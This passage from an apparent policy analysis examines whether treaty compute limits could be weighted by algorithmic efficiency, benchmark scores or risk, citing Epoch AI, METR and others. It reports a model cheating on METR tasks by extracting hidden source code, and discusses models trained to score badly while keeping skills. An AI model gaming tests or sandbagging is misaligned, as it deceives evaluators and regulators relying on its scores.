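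The companies' later documents put more weight on capability itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July 2026, is organised around a safety roadmap and periodic risk reports. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a new discussion of the risks when a model is "significantly more capable" than the models in the last report. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes new "tracked capability levels", which lead to an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models under the EU AI Act, does depend on legal compute thresholds, but OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework does not.

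The early frameworks are weak evidence that the unit would work between states. Each company was comparing its new model with its own older ones, using data it already had. If it got m wrong, it ran a test too early or too late. Under a treaty, the same error could block a lawful run or allow an illegal one.

### The regulatory case

Heim and Koessler thought effective compute could be an equivalent of GDP per capita for AI, if researchers could agree on a basket of tests to define it. It would let people compare models built in quite different ways. Much of their argument for not using it yet is about which tests to choose.

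Loss is relatively easy to measure and improves smoothly with compute, but it may be a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. Tests of practical skills are more relevant, but their scores can jump suddenly and depend on how the tester prompts the model. A company could also choose favourable tests, or train its model to score badly while keeping the underlying skill. Heim and Koessler add that people may mistake a figure combining compute and performance for a complete measure of risk, and so be less likely to do a proper assessment.

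They conclude that effective compute based on loss would be about as good a guide to risk as training compute. That seems too pessimistic where developers' methods differ. Run B should have a lower loss than run A, so a loss-based unit would rank them correctly while a raw count would not. The losses would still have to be measured on the same text, divided into pieces in the same way, and Ho and colleagues name such differences as a source of error in their own data.

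A harder objection to answer is that developers can only forecast m before training, and Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable. A treaty meant to prevent a training run would have to rely on a value declared in advance, perhaps estimated from smaller experiments, and correct it after training.

### When a weight is only a falling cap

Suppose an agreement limits the effective compute of each run to K. For run i:

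m_i × C_i ≤ K, which is the same as C_i ≤ K ÷ m_i

If every developer has the same multiplier m at a given time, the same raw limit, K ÷ m, applies to every run. The limit falls as methods improve and m rises. If K is 4×10^25 FLOP and m doubles every 8.4 months, the figure from Ho and colleagues, the raw limit would be 1.5×10^25 FLOP after one year and 5.5×10^24 FLOP after two. A treaty could list these raw limits in a schedule without mentioning effective compute.

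The same holds for a limit on a country's yearly total. If every term has the same multiplier m, it factors out of the sum, so m × (C₁ + C₂ + …) ≤ K becomes C₁ + C₂ + … ≤ K ÷ m. The multipliers that Ho and colleagues estimate depend only on the date, so all they can do is set how fast a limit on raw compute falls.

Heim and Koessler treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a raw threshold might need to fall to hold risk steady, because society may also get better at defending itself. However, a lower threshold brings in smaller companies and universities. *The Closing Window* also warns that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, somebody could train one on a small cluster that no inspector monitors. Weighting would not solve this, because multiplying a run's compute by 5 does not make its data centre easier to find.

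A single cap on raw compute has to be a compromise when multipliers differ, as they do between runs A and B. One option is to divide K, again 4×10^25, by the geometric mean of the multipliers 1 and 5, about 2.2, which gives a raw limit of 1.8×10^25 FLOP. Developers using the reference method could then reach only 45% of the intended effective compute, while those using B's method could reach 224%. Individual weights would remove both errors if the multipliers were exact. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2.2, the weights would be no more accurate than the compromise in the worst case, and they would require far more information. Weighting is therefore worthwhile only where developers' multipliers differ by more than the error in estimating them.

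Individual weights would also change what a developer gains from a better method. Under a raw cap that follows average progress, a company that doubles its efficiency can train a stronger model than its rivals until the cap catches up. The company's raw allowance would halve at once under a weighted cap, so the better method would save money but not allow it to train a stronger model. This would give the company a good reason to report a low m.

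## How stable are efficiency multipliers?

Efficiency multipliers change far faster than ODPs, and researchers disagree about how fast. Central estimates of the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given result range from 1.57-fold to about 60-fold.

### Estimates of yearly progress

The familiar figure of about threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which compared models by loss and covered only pre-training. In a later review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives the figure a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64, based on updated data. He also says that the study wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and that this could have biased the estimate considerably in either direction.

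Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, held fixed a score that combines 38 tests. They split each model's score into a part due to compute and a part due to its method:

score = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Llama, Meta's openly released models, because models within a generation share a method and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

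That figure depends heavily on k, which rests on only twelve models. The first Llama generation alone implies a yearly improvement factor of 5, the second 4, and Llama 3.1 about 20. When k is low, compute accounts for less of the improvement and better methods account for more. Including statistical error, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. The estimate concerns catch-up, meaning how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has reached it. MIRI grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten tests. At each level, it fitted a trend line to the models that had set a new record for low training compute. The median trend was a 16-fold fall in compute per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels MIRI trusted most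 was a 57-fold fall, which it rounded to 60.

The individual lines fell by anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest used six models released within seven months. It started with Grok 3, which took a very large amount of compute, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less. MIRI acknowledges that methods did not improve that much in a week, though the line stays very steep without Grok 3. Overall, MIRI judges the fall to be about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

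Much of the gap between the two 2025 estimates comes from which models they include and which compute they count. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they believed were trained on other models' outputs, while MIRI included them. MIRI also used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort but counted mostly pre-training compute, so gains from post-training and longer inference appear as savings in training compute.

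Newer figures have not settled the matter. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three separate estimates fall between about 3- and 4-fold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one comes from the price of running models and another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

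The lowest estimate comes from a controlled experiment in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They retrained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, compared them on ten fairly easy tests, and found a yearly gain of 1.57.

| Estimate | Result held fixed | Models compared | Gain per year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
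| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy tests | Small models retrained for the study | 1.57 | 3.9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 27 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Score on 38 combined tests | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6 | 216 |
| MIRI, median | Score on an index of ten tests | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 | 4,096 |
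| MIRI, weighted average | Same | Same | 60 | 216,000 |

If a treaty lowers its compute cap each year to match progress, the cap depends heavily on the estimated rate of progress. A cap on raw compute that started at 4×10^25 FLOP, the size of run A, would fall to 1.5×10^24 FLOP after three years at the threefold rate. At the 60-fold rate it would fall to 1.9×10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 chip could perform in a week. MIRI does not claim that its rate will last three years.

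These figures measure different things. One measures the average fall in loss across a field, another the progress of the most capable models, and another the cost of imitation. Better data would narrow the range for each figure, but the figures would still differ. Negotiators would have to choose which kind of progress the unit should track before scientists could tell them its rate, and states with different strengths would probably prefer different choices.

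### Gains that grow with scale

A method has a single multiplier only if its advantage is the same at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models. They first changed one component at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but combining the improvements in practice gave only 7.9. This supports, at least for pre-training, Davidson and colleagues' suspicion that gains shrink when developers combine techniques.

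Gains of this size cannot explain the 22,000-fold improvement in Ho and colleagues' estimate. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference is due to scale. They trained two designs at many sizes: the transformer, and the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each design reached with a given amount of compute:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

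LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. With the LSTM as the reference method, setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's multiplier:

m = (39.7 ÷ 86.2)^(1 ÷ 0.067) × C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1)

This is roughly 9.4×10^−6 × C^0.39. m rises with the size of the run because the two exponents differ. If they were equal, C would cancel and m would be constant.

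| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | m |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | about 10^13 | 1 |
| 10^16 | 1.5×10^17 | 15 |
| 10^19 | 2.2×10^21 | 220 |
| 10^22 | 3.2×10^25 | 3,200 |

The curves cross near 10^13 FLOP. Below that point the LSTM would be more efficient, and the transformer's multiplier would be less than 1. The transformer's multiplier relative to the LSTM could be 1, 15 or 3,200 depending on the amount of compute, so no single number describes it.

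Only the row for 10^16 FLOP is close to the compute used in the experiments. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so claims about modern models extrapolate over several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they considered gave a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction moves that total to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

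Most improvements do not behave like this. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several components introduced since 2017 from their transformer, its exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089. At that rate, the multiplier would grow by about a third for every thousandfold increase in compute. A treaty could reasonably use constant multipliers for such refinements. However, the switch to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and amount of data together account for 88% of the estimated gain on a logarithmic scale, and the benefit of both depends on size.

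A developer can also misjudge m by measuring it in a small trial. Suppose run B's advantage grows with compute as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, and its developer must declare m after a trial using 1% of the full run's compute. If m is 5 at 10^25 FLOP, it would be only 0.84 at 10^23. The method would look slightly worse than the reference in the trial, and the developer could honestly declare an effective compute of 8.4×10^24 FLOP when the true figure would be 5×10^25.

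### The reference, the test and the data

Whether an efficiency multiplier grows over time can depend on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of transformers that received more compute each year and had a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. The models' multiplier grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2 relative to an ordinary transformer, because both transformer designs benefit equally from the extra compute.

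Under the ozone treaty, replacing CFC-11 with another reference gas would divide every ODP by the same number, so the ratios between gases would stay the same. Changing the reference method for AI preserves the ranking of models on a given test, since a better result always takes more reference compute, but it changes the ratios between them. By the fitted curves, a transformer run of 10^22 FLOP counts as much as 1,000 transformer runs of 10^19 FLOP if the reference is a transformer, but about 14,600 if the reference is an LSTM.

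The choice of reference matters more for a limit on a country's yearly total than for a limit on each run. Negotiators could convert a limit on each run from one reference to another without changing which runs it permits. No conversion would do the same for a yearly total, because the total depends on how the country divides its compute between large and small runs. Compared with a recent reference, an old one would favour countries with many small runs over countries with a few very large ones.

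The value of m also depends on the target result. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes progress look small, because an early method can reach it with modest extra compute. To reach a hard target, an early method might need an almost unlimited amount, which makes m enormous or undefined. The effect is not always large. Hernandez and Brown found similar rates of progress for two levels of accuracy in image recognition. But a treaty concerned with the most advanced models would have to use hard targets, where the problem is worst.

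Much of the apparent improvement in methods may come from better data. Patel and Han trained models using combinations of seven methods and seven text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP of compute, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest method gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44. A regulator that listed one multiplier for each method and another for each text collection would therefore have overstated the combined gain about threefold.

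The advantage of good data may also shrink as models get larger. Patel and Han suspect that large models can make use of text that would waste the limited capacity of small ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web text datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

The choice of test even affected which method or collection did better. At 10^19 FLOP, the NeoX method did worse than the older GPT-2 method on the ten tests but had a lower loss on a separate body of text. Patel and Han think noise may explain this. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than an older collection of ordinary web pages. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English, so much of the Pile probably helped little. The order might well be different on a programming test.

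### Who pays for a distilled model?

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's compute suggests a gain of more than thirtyfold, but adding the teacher's brings the total to 103% of what the teacher needed, which removes the gain. Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, raises the same accounting problem.

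Suppose run B was efficient because it trained on the outputs of run A. B alone used 10^25 FLOP and has a multiplier of 5. If A's 4×10^25 FLOP is included, the total is 5×10^25 FLOP and the multiplier is 1. B's effective compute is 5×10^25 FLOP either way, because it depends only on B's result. But a regulator that applied the multiplier of 5 to the total that includes A would calculate B's effective compute as 2.5×10^26 FLOP.

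Both ways of counting have drawbacks in a limit on raw compute. Leaving out the teacher's compute lets a developer reproduce a strong model with a fraction of the compute originally used to train it. Including it counts the same compute repeatedly, so ten students of run A would add 4×10^26 FLOP to a national total even though A was trained only once. The treaty could divide A's compute among its students, but each share would then change whenever someone trained another student.

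Any of these rules would require inspectors to know which models are distilled. MIRI notes that public information often doesn't reveal this, which makes it hard for researchers to exclude distilled models consistently. A developer may not know the teacher model's training compute if the teacher belongs to a foreign company. Ansari found that existing threshold rules lack independent checks, and this problem extends to distillation.

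Whether to count the savings from distillation depends on the treaty's purpose. MIRI includes distilled models because developers will use existing models to train new ones unless somebody prevents it. Including them is right for estimating how soon a small group could copy a dangerous model. Excluding them makes more sense for comparing the most advanced runs, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but, as Epoch AI observes, does not by itself give access to higher ones. Including distilled models also makes a multiplier depend on other people's decisions. If the owner of a teacher model cut off access, an imitator's efficiency would fall even though its own algorithms were unchanged.

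### Would multipliers keep rising under a cap?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a limit on compute might also slow the growth of multipliers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the experiments that introduced 36 pre-training improvements found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. About half of the improvements would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to hardware equal to eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

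The study counts improvements but does not measure how much each helped. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations to develop. Some of these nine, such as better ways to spread training across many chips, save time or memory and would not raise a multiplier based on FLOP. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. But researchers under a cap would have good reason to use compute more carefully than when it was plentiful.

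Gundlach and colleagues are more optimistic about the effect of a limit, because the largest gains in their analysis appear only as compute grows. The two findings are compatible. Barnett estimates that the experiments that introduced the transformer took just 4×10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Most of the transformer's benefit came later, as developers trained larger models. The fitted curves imply that if a cap had held every run to 10^22 FLOP, the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM would have stopped at about 3,200. Further progress would have needed new methods or better data. Researchers might also have missed some promising methods, since an improvement that depends on scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

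A cap might affect invention more in future. Barnett finds that the compute used to develop new improvements has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that needed almost none. If that growth continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, so a cap near that level could begin to restrict research as well as the training of finished models.

Another reason catch-up progress would probably slow is that part of it comes from learning from stronger models, and a cap would limit how strong new models could become. Data selection could keep improving, however, because Patel and Han's experiments needed no more than 10^19 FLOP per run. *The Closing Window* argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research too, but warns that such restrictions may be hard to verify. Without them, multipliers would probably keep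 rising under a cap, at a rate nobody has yet measured.

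## Could test scores supply the weights?

A treaty could base the weight on the finished model's test score, which would avoid the need to estimate the efficiency of each training method. A score reflects the developer's algorithms, data and post-training together, and the developer need not disclose any of them. The two best-developed candidates are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and the time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete.

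### Combining many tests into one index

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Each benchmark covers a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Few models have taken all the same benchmarks, so comparing their average scores would be unfair. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with both problems by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers use to compare students who sat different exams.

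Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α its slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

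Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit the observed scores. Suppose model X took tests 1 and 2, and model Y took tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 show which model is stronger, and the remaining results then show how hard tests 1 and 3 are. With enough overlap, the index can compare models that have no test in common. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use training compute, so a regulator could compare the index with compute without circular reasoning.

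A single number leaves out differences in skill. Ho and colleagues, who developed this way of combining benchmarks, found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. The choice of benchmarks would therefore favour some developers over others. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would also roughly double its influence on the index, without changing any questions.

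Run C, the invented biological model, would probably have no score, because it could not attempt most of the tests. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, but neither would help with run C.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, measures ability by the time that tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

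chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

In this formula, t is the time a person takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope. The curve has the same shape as Epoch AI's, but uses human time instead of estimated difficulty. The horizon is therefore measured in units of time and has a natural zero. It does not measure how long a model can work, and models usually finish tasks much faster than people.

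METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. A weight based on one set of tasks could therefore be badly wrong for a model built for other tasks.

### Why a score cannot simply multiply compute

Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves". It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty would leave C − D, and therefore every predicted test result, unchanged. The index can therefore show that one model is 10 points above another but not that it is twice as capable, just as 20°C is 10 degrees warmer than 10°C but not twice as hot.

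A weight has to be a ratio, because the treaty multiplies FLOP by it. Suppose run A scores 2.40 and run B scores 2.44 on the scale that Ho and colleagues used before Epoch AI rescaled it. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Zero is set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark, but the researchers could have picked a different benchmark.

| Position of the zero | Score of A | Score of B | A's FLOP × score | B's FLOP × score |
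|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 2.40 | 2.44 | 9.6×10^25 | 2.4×10^25 |
| 2.39 higher | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4×10^23 | 5×10^23 |
| 3 higher | −0.60 | −0.56 | −2.4×10^25 | −5.6×10^24 |

With the original zero point, A's total is about four times B's, so the weighting barely changes the raw count. Raising the zero point by 2.39 puts B ahead. Raising it by 3, to the level of a very hard benchmark, makes both weights negative. A country could then reduce its total by training more models. All three zero points fit the test results equally well.

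The way out is to convert scores into compute. In the equation that Ho and colleagues used to estimate yearly progress, a score rises by k each time the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1. Solving it for compute gives:

E = e^((score − b) ÷ k)

E is the compute that the reference method would need to reach the score, and b is a constant that describes the quality of that method. Moving the zero of the score scale changes the score and b by the same amount, so E stays the same. Run A used the reference method, so its E is its actual compute, 4×10^25 FLOP. Run B's score is 0.04 higher. With the average k of 0.168, its E is e^(0.04 ÷ 0.168) = 1.27 times A's, or 5.1×10^25 FLOP, which is close to the 5×10^25 implied by B's fivefold efficiency.

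This formula does not include B's own compute. E is again effective compute, with a test score as the fixed result. The score already reflects B's compute, so multiplying E by B's FLOP would count it twice. A capability weight is therefore not a separate option from an efficiency weight, once the treaty converts the scores properly.

The conversion assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and that k is the same for every method and every size of run. Ho and colleagues' estimates of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. The choice of k has little effect when two models score as close together as A and B, but a large effect when their scores are far apart. GPT-5 scores 1.05 points above GPT-4, so its effective compute would be about 190 times GPT-4's if k is 0.20, 520 times if k is 0.168, and 6,300 times if k is 0.12.

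Errors in the score grow in the same way, so an error of 0.1 changes E by a factor of 1.8 at the average k. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 points of one another, so an error of that size could change their order.

Time horizons do permit ratios, but these are ratios of how long tasks take humans. Ho and colleagues also fitted a curve relating their scores to METR's horizons. Together with the average k, that curve implies that doubling a model's horizon with the same method takes about three times the compute. Negotiators could still give a model with twice the horizon twice the weight, but that would be a policy choice, since METR cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over.

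### Scores that change while the model stays the same

The software around a model can affect its score more than almost anything else in the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard set-up, which lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. The higher score came from a set-up that also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

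TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That was 34 points higher than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard set-up. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that the figures came from different set-ups.

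This could matter in an index. On a benchmark as steep as the original ARC-AGI, a rise from 62.7% to 99.9% would by itself imply a gain of about 30 ECI points, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Dozens of other benchmarks would dilute the effect, but a change of set-up could raise scores on several of them at once.

Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the revision a month later, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left a set of 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly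 the same.

Such errors can distort a weight based on the raw score without changing how the models rank. The ECI would be less vulnerable, because a general rise in scores would lower its estimate of the test's difficulty rather than raise its estimates of the models' capability. That protection depends on retesting all the models, including old ones that their developers may have withdrawn.

Time horizons have moved even more. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's rose from 16 to 59, although neither model had changed. METR had measured how long people took for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

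In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had flattened its fitted curves, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also tested other reasonable choices. Using different curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

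The widest spread came in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

| Model | What METR varied | 50% time horizon |
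|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (one version) | Old or new set of tasks | 8.5 or 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Old or new set of tasks | 138 or 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All tasks or private tasks only | 12 or 7.2 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating fails, does not count, or succeeds | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |

A weight proportional to the horizon would have varied at least 24-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol. Converting the horizon into effective compute would widen that range to roughly 150-fold, using the rough rule that doubling the horizon takes three times the compute. The rule comes from much weaker models, so the 150-fold figure shows only the scale of the problem.

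Statistical error adds to these differences. METR's 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 hours for the 11.3-hour figure, and from 13 to 11,400 hours for the 71-hour figure. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. A treaty body would need similar room for judgement, which is hard to write into a formula.

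### When models outgrow the tests

As models improve, benchmarks tend to saturate, meaning that the best models approach the maximum score. Epoch AI estimates that this usually takes one to three years. ARC-AGI-3 took less time. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. OpenAI also claims that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 100% on ExploitBench.

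Scores near the ceiling contain very little information. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the difference between 99% and 99.9% corresponds to 11 ECI points but might reflect only one or two questions. Epoch AI guards against this by requiring four scores between 10% and 90%, but that could leave the strongest models, which a treaty would most need to weigh, without an index value.

METR has the same difficulty. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and it now labels all horizons above 16 hours unreliable. Harder tests would restore the range, but adding them to the ECI can slightly change the scores of models already in it, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. A run that was just under a limit could therefore end up over it after training had finished.

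### Scores arrive after training

A chemist can estimate a gas's ODP from its lifetime and structure before any factory makes it in bulk, but no one can measure a model's score until there is a model to test. By then the developer has already used the compute, and a limit can only lead to a penalty or restrictions on how people use the model. Developers could forecast the score, but Heim and Koessler considered such forecasts highly unreliable.

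Testing also takes METR at least one to two weeks per model, partly because it has to find a suitable set-up and check by hand for cheating. It does not test every important release, and its list of models without a time horizon has included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Testing partly trained versions, as Anthropic's early policy required, would help. A treaty could require developers to stop training once a partly trained model reached a certain score. Training would have to pause for each test or continue while testers worked, and later post-training could still raise the score. These tests could limit an individual run, but a government could not know in January how much of its yearly allowance a planned run would use.

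### The advantage of a low score

Today developers usually want high scores, because high scores attract customers and investors. Epoch AI therefore runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, so that developers cannot exaggerate by publishing only their best results. Under a weighted compute limit, a lower score would mean a lower weight and allow more training. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that limits on estimated risk may encourage artificially low estimates. Limits based on capability would similarly tempt developers to produce artificially low scores.

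A developer could keep its score low without cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained how to get much better results from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low scores had puzzled the company. OpenAI had an incentive to publicise the fix. If a low score had brought a larger compute allowance, it could have accepted the official result and said nothing. Counting cheating as failure would also favour the developer, since that method gave GPT-5.6 Sol the shortest of its three horizons.

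Independent testers reduce the problem but still depend on the developer. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its unedited reasoning, along with a setup guide. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's published account. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Commercial pressure would provide some protection against understated scores, because a company cannot easily advertise a model as the best in the world while telling a regulator that it is mediocre. A regulator could also use the highest score that anyone obtains, including customers and rivals. Neither safeguard works for a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

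### Could scores at least sort models into classes?

Weights might not need such precision. Koessler and colleagues recommend using training compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for extra safety measures before a risky step such as releasing a model. A treaty could similarly sort models into a few broad classes.

METR's figures allow a rough test of this idea. Suppose models were sorted into three classes, with time horizons of under one hour, one to eight hours, and over eight hours. The new set of tasks would have left GPT-4 in the lowest class and GPT-5 in the middle one. GPT-5.6 Sol would be in the top class however METR treated its cheating. Only Claude Opus 4.6 would change class, because its horizon is 12 hours on all tasks but 7.2 hours on private ones.

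Broad classes therefore remove most of the instability, except near a boundary. The effect of a mistake there depends on what the class determines. If the top class had twice the weight of the middle one, the choice of tasks would double the compute counted for Opus 4.6. If the class only triggered a review, the same mistake would cause one unnecessary or missed review, and regulators could make a missed review less likely by setting the boundary lower.

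Classes would also need frequent revision. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the leading models would cross the range from one to eight hours in about nine months. Every new frontier model would soon be in the top class, so the classes would no longer distinguish between them.

Classes do not solve the timing problem either. A treaty could base the weight of a developer's next run on the class of its last model, which would be known in advance, but this would miss sudden improvements. If run B's developer had used the reference method for its previous model, run B would have a weight of 1 despite its fivefold advantage.

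Test results are more dependable for measuring progress across the whole field. METR stands by its long-run trend in time horizons but not by the exact figure for any one model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would use tests in roughly this way, though not as the main trigger for a pause, because they cannot reveal dangers nobody has thought to test for. When a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, the expert panel could lower the raw FLOP limit for everyone. But a limit low enough to stop run B's method from surpassing run A would hold developers still using the reference method to a fifth of run A's compute.

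## Could the weight measure risk?

Two models with identical test scores can pose very different risks. One developer might block dangerous requests and guard its model against theft, while another publishes its model for anyone to use. A weight that measured risk would differ between the two models. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who studies the economics of AI governance, proposed such a weight in a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum.

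### Permits with a risk multiplier

Under the plan, a regulator would identify high-stakes training runs by their compute and by signs of their capability. It would then cap the total compute available for such runs over a set period. Developers would need permits, measured in units of compute, and could buy them at auction or from one another. A risk multiplier, informed by independent evaluations, would adjust the number of permits a developer needs per FLOP. Strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would reduce that number, and weak safeguards would increase it. The regulator would enforce the rules through random audits and escalating penalties.

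Christoph gives no values for the multiplier, so we will assume it can range from 0.5 to 2 and apply it to run A, the invented general model of 4×10^25 FLOP.

| Risk multiplier | Permits that run A needs | Largest run possible with 4×10^25 permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2×10^25 | 8×10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 4×10^25 | 4×10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 8×10^25 | 2×10^25 FLOP |

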